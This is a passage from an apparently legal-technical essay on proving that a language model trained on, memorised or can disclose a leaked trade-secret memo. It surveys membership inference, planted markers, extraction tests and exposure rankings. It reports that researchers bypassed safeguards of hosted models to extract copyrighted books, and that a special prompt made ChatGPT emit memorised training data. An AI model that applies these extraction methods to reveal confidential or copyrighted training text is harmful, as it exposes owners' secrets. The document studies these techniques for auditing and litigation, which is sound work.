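Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish that a test on a commercial model has a low false positive rate. The false positive rate here is how often a model trained without the memo would still have such a low loss on it. Measuring this directly would require training the same model many times without the memo. Testers instead measure how often the existing model has a low loss on other documents, which is a different quantity. Half of all models trained without the memo might still have a low loss on it, and testing more documents on the existing model would not reveal this.

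Suitable comparison documents are also hard to choose. Later documents differ in topic and style. Documents from just before and just after the developer's cutoff date are more alike, but they don't help with older texts, and stated cutoff dates are often inexact. Unpublished drafts of the same document are a flawed control because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, publication changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on none of the books' pages would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because fans and reviewers have written so much about him.

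That last objection is weaker for a trade secret, because nobody reviews or quotes an obscure process memo. If the trade had discussed the four settings online, they might no longer be secret. But the memo may share wording with the firm's public data sheets or a template that its contractor uses for every client. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag texts that closely resemble a training text, and they imagined a defendant showing this to a jury. Banaei and colleagues measured a broader version of the problem. Scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data still gained 0.042 per token in log-probability because the model had trained on other papers. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023. A model trained on a lot of coatings literature could therefore look as if it had trained on the memo.

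Tests can also miss text that was in the training data, which is just as much of a problem. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), Ertan, Böge and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded documents and then tested for the originals. Nine tests performed sharply worse, and the researchers concluded that such tests are insufficient on their own. Rewording is a particular problem for trade secrets, because a paraphrase that keeps the four settings contains the whole secret but removes most of what the test detects. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also notes that a lightly modified text may preserve sensitive information without matching the original string.

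Zhang and colleagues' "cannot" is right for closed models but too strong for a model with a published training recipe. Banaei and colleagues found that the model from a second official training run, which used the same data in a different order, was nearly as good a reference as the ideal one. However, anyone with enough access to the data to train such a reference could search it for the memo instead.

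### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference tests whether a collection was in the training data by combining small effects across many documents. In the version by Maini and colleagues, the owner supplies the suspect texts and some unpublished texts of the same kind, and the tester divides both sets in two. The tester computes many membership scores on the first halves and fits a simple model to find which scores separate suspect from unpublished text. The tester then applies that model to the second halves and checks whether the difference between the two sets is larger than chance would explain. With about 1,000 text sequences, the method correctly detected the training portions of the Pile and produced no false positives when both sets came from outside the training data. The significance threshold was a lenient 0.1, so a court might want stronger evidence.

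Banaei and colleagues needed far fewer documents. With their near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used, at a 5% false positive rate. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, a more realistic choice, they needed 87 pairs. The method fails badly with the wrong control. When they used StackExchange posts as the control for 13 papers that were never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

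*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that creators rarely set aside unpublished texts suitable as a control, and that even slight differences between the control and the tested texts produce false positives. It proposes generating artificial control texts, but these may also differ from the real ones.

The invented firm has only one memo, which is too little for this approach. If the contractor had exposed a folder of a hundred memos, and the firm had a hundred similar ones that never left its own system, the firm could test the folder as a whole. A positive result would not confirm that the important memo was in the data, but it would make that more likely, since a crawler that copied the folder probably copied everything in it.

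### Planted markers

A planted marker is a unique random string that the owner puts into a document before any leak. Suppose the invented firm had generated 1,000 random strings, picked one at random to put in the memo and kept the other 999 unused. The unused strings serve as a control, which ordinary documents lack. The firm later computes a model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the model was never trained on the marker, nothing distinguishes the marker from the rest, so it has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss, however the developer built the model and whatever else was in the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, the false positive rate for finishing in the top $k$ of a set of candidates $\mathcal{X}$ is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$.

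The marker test's false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is again different from the probability that the accusation is wrong. With the earlier 5% starting point, and if the marker test also catches only 10% of true cases, a positive result would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary test. The firm would also have to report every test it ran, because if it tried 20 models that had never trained on the marker, the chance of at least one false hit would be about 2%. It should also be able to prove when it drew the string, for example with a dated record held by someone else, because an opponent will ask whether it chose the string after seeing the results.

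A high ranking for the memo's actual settings would not show that the model trained on the memo. The firm's engineers chose those settings because they work, so a model trained on other chemistry texts might rank them above random alternatives anyway.

Markers can fail because models often do not retain them. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, looked for hashes, which are random-looking strings that software computes from files, in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. They could reliably detect hashes that had occurred at least about 90 times, and a few of the longest gave a very clear signal after only 12 occurrences. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, had less success with a model of 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted machine-generated sentences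 into books and could not detect them after 100 repetitions. Detection reached an AUC of 0.748 for sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times. The difference in model size probably explains much of the gap between the two studies.

A short memo containing 90 copies of a marker would look very odd. Firms worried about bulk leaks would do better to put the same marker in all their confidential documents than a different one in each. The shared marker would make a large leak easier to detect, although a positive result would show only that some of those documents were in the data. A different marker in each document would show which document was in the data, but there would probably be too few copies of it to detect.

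Developers' cleaning software may also remove markers. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses the risk that deduplication software will remove repeated sequences, and acknowledges that a determined developer could target them. Invisible characters seem to survive better. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that only one of the cleaning procedures it reproduced, the Pile's, removed any of them, and it removed only seven. Another design hides a secret pattern in the choice of word pairs that occur together. According to *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), a tester can look for the pattern in a model's generated text without token probabilities, which would suit hosted models. However, the design is meant for datasets, and a single memo contains few word pairs.

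Most owners will not have planted test strings in their documents. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. Many documents already contain random strings, such as hashes or shortened web links, and a tester who knows how such strings are made can generate any number of unused ones for comparison. In trials on models with known training data, the method detected collections that contained such strings and raised no false alarms. If the invented memo included a hash or a random document number that appears nowhere else, the firm could use it in the same way. The test would probably miss a string that occurred only once, but it costs little to run and its false positive rate is reliable.

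### Searching the data itself

Some developers publish their training data along with the weights, so the owner can search it directly. Wei and colleagues used a public search tool to count exact matches in BLOOM's data. Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's data for passages of at least 40 words that matched their candidate documents, and replaced 156 candidates that were already there. A match like this is far stronger evidence than any statistical test provides. A failed search is less conclusive, because it can miss paraphrases and shorter fragments. The owner should run the search on its own machines, since typing the memo into someone else's search tool would disclose it.

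But most open-weight models are released without their training data, and the owner then needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to search it. In American litigation each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a court can order a developer to let an expert search its training data under confidentiality terms. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* describes a growing consensus among federal courts that plaintiffs should identify their secrets before this exchange of evidence or early in it. In 2025, however, the Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara v. Ruifeng* that federal law does not require a particularised description beforehand. Identifying the secrets early should be easier for the coatings firm, which can describe its four settings precisely under seal, than for a plaintiff who claims "protocols and frameworks".

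Ordinary documents may be enough. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and did not consider any technical analysis of the model. For the invented memo, the contractor's server log could show which crawler fetched the file and when. If the crawler belonged to Common Crawl, the firm can look up the file's address in its public index. If it belonged to the developer, the developer should have its own records. These records don't quite prove that the model was trained on the memo, because developers discard much of what they collect, but they narrow the dispute to what happened between collection and training.

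Transparency laws give the firm only limited help. California's AB 2013, the AI Training Data Transparency Act, requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of the datasets they trained on. A summary might identify a particular web crawl, so the firm would know where to look next, but it would not list an individual memo among billions of pages.

In *X.AI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's AI company asked a federal court in California to block the law requiring these summaries, arguing that it would force the company to reveal its trade secrets and so take its property unconstitutionally. In March 2026 the court refused a preliminary injunction. According to Foley Hoag, it accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that X.AI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not identified any dataset, or way of using one, that differed from its competitors'.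 A developer with better evidence could still use the trade secret argument to resist public disclosure. The argument should carry less weight against a claimant in a lawsuit, because inspection by one expert under a protective order is much less intrusive.

### Presence, absence and secrecy

If the search finds the memo in the training data, that establishes how the developer got the text, which matters for any claim against it, but does not show that anyone can get the text out of the model. Hartmann and colleagues observe that even a successful membership test shows only that the model retained something about a text, not what it retained. Of the 1,000 texts that a membership test by Hayes and colleagues ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest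 of the 713, someone would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Their model was small, and larger models repeat more of their training data, but a rival learns nothing from a document that only shifted some of the model's probabilities. It is much safer to infer from a long verbatim passage in the output that the training data contained a copy.

A developer also cannot use a negative test to prove that the memo was never in its data, because the test would probably have been negative even if the memo had been there. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the basic test missed 96% of the documents that had been inserted once, even with a reference model that no litigant will have.

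## Measuring how readily the model repeats the text

Researchers usually measure how readily a model repeats a text by giving it the beginning of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest. Some models can reproduce famous books almost in full this way. A model will probably not reproduce a confidential memo that was online once, though most of the direct evidence comes from models far smaller than today's commercial ones.

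### Known-opening extraction

The usual version of known-opening extraction, which researchers call discoverable extraction, uses 100 tokens of a document. The tester gives the model the first 50 and compares the next 50 it generates with the remaining 50 in the original. Fifty tokens is roughly 37 words, and an exact match of that length is very unlikely to be a coincidence unless the passage is a stock phrase that the model could have learned elsewhere. The tester normally has the model choose the most probable token at every step, so a given opening always produces the same continuation and the test has a yes-or-no result.

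The invented memo is 1,200 words long, or about 1,600 tokens, so the coatings firm could start the test at hundreds of places in it. To test the passage that matters, which states the four settings, the firm would give the model the text just before it and check whether the model produces the right numbers. A rival could not run this test without the memo.

Much of what researchers know about this test comes from Carlini and colleagues' *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), which used models that are small by current standards. *Memorization* (2025) summarises their finding that a model reproduces more of its training data if it is larger, if it is given a longer opening, and if the data contained more copies of the text. Later studies have found the same three effects and measured them better.

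### Counting attempts

Commercial chatbots usually pick among the probable tokens at random, so a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. If the true continuation consists of the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the probability that a single attempt produces all of them is

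$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{k} p(x_t \mid \text{opening},\, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants at least a 95% chance of success needs $n \ge \log(0.05)/\log(1-p)$ attempts. The table applies this to 50 tokens of the invented memo. The average in the table is a geometric mean, the number whose 50th power is $p$.

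| Average probability per token | Probability of all 50 tokens in one attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.0052 | 580 |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | about 210,000 |

A model that gives each correct token in a passage a probability of 0.80 has learned a lot about it, but would almost never reproduce all of it word for word.

The average can mislead when the secret is only a small part of the passage. Suppose that 42 of the 50 tokens are ordinary wording, to which the model gives a probability of 0.99 each, and the other eight state the settings, at 0.2 each. The average is about 0.77. Another model could have the same average by giving each token of the wording about 0.74 and each token of the settings 0.95. If the tester supplies the true wording around the settings, the second model gets all eight tokens right in about 66% of attempts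 and the first in about three out of a million. The firm should therefore report the probability of the settings, which are the secret, separately from that of the surrounding wording.

A yes-or-no test of a single continuation misses much of the text a model can repeat. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the most probable continuation matched the original for 36 tokens, then diverged for good because a wrong token was slightly more probable than the right one. With random sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, or about one in six. The researchers also tested 10,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, which were in the training data of the Pythia models. The yes-or-no test extracted 1.3% of them from a model with 2.8 billion weights, compared with 9.04% with unlimited attempts. For a model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07%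 and 16.07%.

With enough attempts, a model might produce any text by luck, so the researchers ran the same test on emails that the model had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of these emails reached a 90% chance of being extracted, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The yes-or-no test can also exaggerate the risk from a user who gets only a few tries. It counted a certain number of emails as extractable, but the smaller model needed more than 17 attempts per email before that many had a 50% chance of being extracted.

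### Near misses

Requiring an exact match also undercounts what a model has retained. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, report that one of Meta's Llama models reproduced a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with a probability of 14.3%. Counting just two other continuations with trivial differences raised the probability to at least 35.8%. For some passages, it rose from zero to more than 85%. Counting near matches also raised the share of passages in a sample of Wikipedia text that they could extract from a model with 32 billion weights, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

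The firm needs to check whether the output attaches the right values to the right process steps, whatever the surrounding words are. Approximate and exact matching can both get this wrong. A test that tolerates five changed tokens in 50 would count a continuation that gets the memo's prose right and all four settings wrong. An exact test would reject a paraphrase with all four settings correct, which would be far more useful to a competitor.

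A correct answer should also be compared with a control, such as the answer from a model that the same developer released before the leak. If the earlier model gives the same settings with a similar probability, the later model's answer is poor evidence that it memorised the memo. Matches on standard wording are even weaker evidence. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that a one-billion-parameter model had memorised, many of them software licences and other boilerplate, and removed every exact occurrence from the training data. The retrained model could still complete a significant fraction of them.

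### What makes a model repeat more

Model size has a large effect. On the Enron emails, the yes-or-no test gave an extraction rate of 0.76% for a Pythia model with one billion weights, about a quarter of the rate for the model with 12 billion.

A longer opening can have an even larger effect. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with openings of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with openings of 800 tokens. But the gains levelled off, and the researchers could not extract parts of other books no matter how much text they supplied. The invented firm could provide a long opening if the settings come late in its memo, but it would have to make sure that the opening did not mention them.

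The best evidence on how repetition in the training data affects memorisation comes from a controlled experiment, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with one and eight billion weights, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. More copies led to more memorisation, but the effect depended on how much other data the model was trained on. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion.

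The order of the data mattered too. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished one-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. It memorised more when they inserted the texts only during the last quarter than when they spread them throughout. Two developers with the same crawl could therefore end up with models that pose very different risks, and the coatings firm is unlikely to know when in training a developer used its memo.

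### What researchers have extracted from books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, they gave the model 50 tokens of text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, then calculated how much of each book the extractable passages covered.

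Most models had memorised little of most books. Even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, coverage of most books was below 2%. However, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and 43% of the book was in passages that the model would produce at least half the time. The researchers generated nearly the whole book, in order, from an opening of six tokens. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, was less than 0.4%. On average, the model could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, so one can infer very little about any particular document from an average.

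This study has strong controls. In four books published after the Llama models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations came close to the 0.1% threshold. For unique text from one of these books, the highest probabilities were around one in ten quadrillion. The threshold is therefore a very cautious test of memorisation, although a court might consider a passage that takes a thousand attempts hard to obtain.

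Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested hosted models, which have safeguards against this kind of copying. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models, giving each model only a short passage from the start of the book. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

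| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of the other two. They used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. Developers have since replaced all four models. Most of the other attempts on books still in copyright recovered no more than 10%. The researchers recovered nothing from any model for one of the thirteen books, the romance novel *The Duchess War*.

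### What the 85–90% figure measures

Tishler reported that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. That result comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries of book excerpts into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 other books and generated 100 outputs for each excerpt. The score is the share of a book's words that fall in a run of at least five words matching any of the outputs, after removing overlaps with the summary.

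A model can therefore score 85–90% without reciting most of a book. When the fine-tuning used a different author's books, the average score was 48.5%. More than three quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Models repeated much more of a few books in long runs. In GPT-4o's outputs, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and the longest passage from any book exceeded 460 words.

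Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind the headline figure is invalid. A five-word match is far below the usual minimum of about 37 words, and a capable model may produce short matches by recombining names, events and phrases from a detailed summary. Cooper, who co-wrote both of the book studies above, accepts that the long passages are genuine. Cooper also says that the preprint lacks a breakdown by length, but the current version includes one, and it supports both points.

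In the preprint, Liu and colleagues compared outputs written for one book with an unrelated book and found an average score of 11%, so common phrases cannot explain most of the 48.5%. But those outputs came from summaries of a different book, so this control can't show how much a summary reveals about its own book. GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on artificial stories instead of real books, which suggests that the summaries may account for a sizeable part of some scores. The researchers did not test the models on books published after the models were trained, which would have measured this properly.

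For a trade secret, the more important result is that a single model's scores fell after it was trained as a chat assistant and rose again after fine-tuning. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored as high as 92% before chat training, with matching passages of up to 2,680 words. The chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5% on the same books, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning. The scores have the same weaknesses as before, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the chat version had retained text that it no longer produced. *Memorization* found something similar with a different technique, which extracted significantly more from the chat version of a Llama 3.1 model but no more from the original.

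### From famous books to one memo

Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.70), probably because popular books appear online more often. If the crawler copied the invented memo once and nobody reposted it, the book results provide little direct evidence about the memo.

A text's fame seems to matter less than the number of copies that fame produces. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular old books equally often, the one-billion-parameter model memorised both kinds about equally well, and the larger model memorised the popular ones only slightly better. So the memo's obscurity would not protect it from memorisation if it appeared in the training data dozens of times, for example because other sites had mirrored the contractor's server. If the firm can search the data, it should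 count all the copies instead of stopping at the first match.

Exact recall was rare in the same experiment when the model saw only a few copies of a text. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability that the eight-billion-parameter model gave the text, but it began to reproduce passages exactly only at 16 copies. The experiment used 100 billion tokens of training data. Commercial developers use far more (Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion), so a single memo would be a much smaller share of the data, which would tend to make recall less likely. Their models are also much larger, which would tend to make recall more likely, and the experiment can't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

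However, the models trained on 100 billion tokens became more accurate on three sets of test questions after a single exposure to the questions and answers. Two of these sets required only a choice between given answers, which is easier than producing an answer unprompted. A model trained once on the memo might therefore rate the true settings as more likely than plausible alternatives without being able to produce them unprompted.

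The biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted are perhaps closer to a process memo, because they contain arbitrary details like birthdays and email addresses. With 16 copies, the larger model filled in a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the person's name. It also memorised some kinds of detail better than others, even from the same document, so a model might reproduce three of the firm's settings correctly and get the fourth wrong. Models trained on many paraphrases of the biographies could still supply the details, so circulating the memo in different words would not necessarily make the settings safer.

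On this evidence, a model trained on the memo once, early on, and in a vast collection would probably not reproduce all four settings, even if prompted with the memo's true opening. The firm would have more reason to worry if the developer had trained the model on many copies of the memo, or on the memo near the end of training.

### Models fine-tuned on a company's documents

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own files creates much better conditions for memorisation. The memo might be one of ten thousand documents instead of one of billions. Developers often train on a small dataset several times, repeating the memo with each pass. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no large body of training data follows it.

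*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) confirms that models for writing software memorise their fine-tuning data. Duplicates in that data made extraction much easier, and prompting with longer openings also helped. Smaller models were more affected than larger ones, the reverse of the usual pattern for pretraining, so a company shouldn't assume that a small in-house model is safe. Fine-tuning also made some of the original training data harder to extract. This doesn't contradict the book experiments, because fine-tuning on summaries of novels pushes a model towards different kinds of output than fine-tuning on code does.

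Repetition is not the only factor in memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that the way a model learns a passage during fine-tuning depends on how much the passage overlaps with the model's earlier training data. Passages that models memorised generally shared more short phrases with that data than similar passages they did not memorise. Enron emails were an exception for one model, probably because many of them share headers and disclaimers. A process memo may likewise combine a common template with uncommon numbers, so a high overall rate of recall for a company's documents would not show that the model had learned the numbers.

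These experiments use code and the long-public Enron emails as stand-ins for confidential business files, so they support only a general conclusion about such files. But a company can measure its own risk fairly easily, because it has the model, the documents and a record of how many times it trained on each. If only employees with a duty of confidence can use the model, extraction may not disclose anything to an outsider. The company should still measure the risk before a supplier offers the same model to other customers.

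### Open-weight and hosted models

As with a membership test, anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can directly calculate the probability it assigns to a passage. They can also choose how the model picks its tokens, make as many attempts as they like and fine-tune the model, all without the developer knowing. The downloaded weights do not change, so an expert for the other side can repeat the test years later and should get the same result.

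Users of a hosted model normally have to estimate the probability by repeated sampling. According to Cooper and colleagues, a reliable estimate of a near-verbatim probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples. The provider can limit the number of requests, notice unusual patterns or replace the model during the test.

Limits on the number of requests protect better than price does. The least favourable row in the table for the invented memo required about 210,000 attempts. At the prices Cooper gives for a fine-tuned GPT-4o, that many attempts, each with 50 tokens in and 50 out, would cost about $200. A rival would find it harder to recognise the right answer among up to 210,000 different ones, so the number of attempts the firm needs understates the rival's work.

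The same number can also overstate that work, because it assumes random sampling. A more systematic search keeps several promising continuations at once and extends the best. Cooper and colleagues note in their study of books that such a search often recovers a near-exact version of a passage in one try, even when random sampling would need about a thousand tries. Anyone can run this search on an open-weight model, but providers of hosted models do not usually offer it.

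### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

A developer may cite failed attempts to extract the memo as evidence that its model does not disclose it. How much these failures prove depends on the testing method. The yes-or-no test missed most of the Enron emails that repeated sampling could extract, exact matching missed passages reproduced with small changes, and prompting with short openings missed most of what one model had retained of *Beloved*.

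Refusals from a hosted model are even less informative. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that it may still have memorised the rest. They also found that it sometimes refused a request and later answered the same one. The response may have varied by chance, and a provider may also change its safeguards without announcing it. A test result for a hosted model therefore applies only to the version tested and the date of the test.

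Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sleeping Secrets* that further fine-tuning could bring back associations that a model had learned but no longer readily gave, though it was far less effective for random pairings. Four process settings probably fall somewhere between the two, since they are hard to guess but have to make chemical sense together.

A developer of an open-weight model can offer much stronger evidence than failed attempts to extract the settings. It can calculate how probable the settings are after short and long openings, in both the released model and the version from before chat training, and compare the results with those for alternative settings and for an earlier model. If the true settings are about as improbable as the alternatives in every test, that is evidence that the model did not retain them in a usable form. The coatings firm would have to give the memo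 to the developer's expert under a confidentiality order, or run the calculation itself on the downloaded weights.

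## Whether someone who does not know the secret could find it

The coatings firm in the invented case has the memo, so it knows the words that lead up to the four settings and can recognise a right answer. A competitor has neither advantage, so it might get nothing useful from a model that completes the memo perfectly when given the true opening.

### Searching without the original

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, searched OpenAI's GPT-2 for memorised text without access to its training data. They generated 600,000 samples, some with no prompt and some from a few words of ordinary web text. They then ranked the samples by how probable they were under GPT-2 compared with a yardstick, such as a smaller model or a file-compression program, and picked 1,800 candidates from near the top of the rankings. Of these, 604 contained memorised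 text. With the best combination of methods, 67% of candidates did.

Much of the extracted text was mundane, including news headlines, software licences and forum posts, but it also included contact details for private individuals and random strings that appeared in only one training document. A model might therefore reproduce a secret from a single leaked memo, although each of the one-document strings the researchers list occurred at least ten times within its document. The researchers were also collecting whatever the model produced, whereas a rival would want one particular memo.

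Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured how much difference a passage's true opening makes. They prompted GPT-Neo, a six-billion-parameter model, with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated several hundred billion tokens and searched the model's public training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Of 5,010 passages that the model was known to complete from their true openings, only 1,799, just over a third, also appeared in the text generated from random snippets.

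That share is probably too high for an obscure document, because the passages in this comparison were unusually easy to extract. The model could complete 30% of them from their openings, compared with the usual 1% or so of training data.

Nasr and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Under ordinary prompting, copied passages made up only 0.02% of its output. They then found a kind of prompt that made it stop behaving like a chatbot, and for $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. When they gave the same model the true openings of the 1,000 longest passages, it completed only 3.5% of them. A related model with less chat training completed 75%. So even if a chat model fails to complete a secret text when the owner gives it the opening, an outsider may still be able to extract that text.

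The technique was specific to that model, which OpenAI has since replaced. More recent work on commercial models has not shown that a competitor who doesn't know the secret could find what its owner can find by testing for it. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a *Harry Potter* book from some hosted models, but they started with the book's own opening and had the book to compare the output with.

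### Recognising a true answer

All of these researchers needed something to check the models' outputs against. Carlini and colleagues searched Google for exact matches, and OpenAI then looked for the candidates in GPT-2's training data. Nasr and colleagues assembled nine terabytes of web text to stand in for ChatGPT's unpublished training data. They also searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 online, compared with 70 in their own collection. The other 344 could have been inventions, or real text that Google did not index.

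Nasr and colleagues concede that, without a reliable way to tell training data from other output, their work measures memorisation but is not really an attack. To identify training data, they tried a score that compares the model's confidence in a text with how well the text compresses. They report precision "above 30%" from the manual search, which they describe as high but which would leave a rival with many false leads.

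More basically, a web search can confirm only text that is on the web. If a rival could look up the four settings online, so could anyone else, and the model would hardly matter. If the contractor's server was the only place that ever published the memo, a search after the nine days would probably find nothing, and the rival would have no reason to prefer the true settings to invented ones. Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-2. It produced some working web addresses whose source they could not identify, so they did not count them as memorised. It also reproduced pages that had since disappeared from the web, and the researchers describe such models as an unintentional archive of removed material.

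It would be risky for the rival to trust an answer because it reads like a real internal document, since models sometimes splice memorised passages together. GPT-2 wrote a news story about a real 2013 murder and named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. An answer could likewise have the style and headings of the coatings memo but contain another company's temperatures.

### Credentials, which anyone can check by using them

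Programmers often leave passwords and access keys in their code. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026), a study of access keys in hosted models, cites earlier work that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Unlike a process setting, a key is easy to verify by testing whether it opens the account.

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) shows why apparent secrets in a model's output need to be verified. The researchers collected 8,127 suggestions from GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and 2,702 of them contained a credential in the correct format. When they tried using some types of key, two worked, but both were examples from the public documentation of Stripe, a payments company. The researchers did not establish whether most of the 2,702 credentials were secret.

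Copilot may still have memorised real credentials, because the researchers tested only some types and a key that fails may be a real one that its owner has cancelled. The coatings firm can likewise change its passwords after a leak, but not the temperature at which its coating cures best.

### Ranking the possible values

Sometimes a competitor knows the form of a secret and lacks only the value. A coatings chemist would expect the memo to give a curing temperature, and would know roughly what range to consider. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised a measure for this situation, called exposure. The tester puts every possible value into the same sentence and ranks the sentences by the probability the model assigns to them. If $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible values, then

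$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2(\text{rank of the true value})$$

A true value that ranks first out of 1,000 has an exposure of $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. If it ranks tenth, the exposure is about 6.6 bits. Someone who tried the values in the model's order would then find the right one on the tenth attempt, whereas guessing without the model would take about 500 attempts on average.

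In one experiment, researchers added a sentence containing a random nine-digit number to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. Out of a billion possible numbers, the model gave the true one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the next most likely number, which differed by a single digit. But the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, and the true number began with 2. A user who let the model finish the sentence could easily have missed the number, although a systematic ranking would find it.

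A rival could use such a ranking to confirm a guess. Suppose the rival hears from an equipment supplier that the firm cures its coating at about 185°C. It can put 185 and nearby temperatures into a plausible sentence and compare the probabilities the model gives them. If 185 is far more probable than 184 or 186, for no obvious chemical reason, the model may well have learned the number from a document.

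The top-ranked value may not be the secret, though, because some value always ranks first, even in a model that never trained on the memo. Only someone who already knows the true value can calculate its exposure. The rival has only the ranking, and must judge from how far the top value leads and whether a model released before the leak also ranks it first. The rival also needs the model's probabilities, so this works best on an open-weight model.

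Exposure tends to be low when a text is rare in a large collection. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by inserting random phrases into its training data. Phrases that made up about one in a billion training sequences had negligible exposure. Even a phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits, and the researchers' search method could not recover it.

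However, ten bits of exposure matters more for a process setting than for a random phrase. About one in 1,000 candidates would rank at least as high as the true one, which is still a huge number of phrases but might be only one temperature. The coatings firm should therefore compare the exposure of each setting with the number of values a chemist would seriously consider, which may be far fewer than 1,000.

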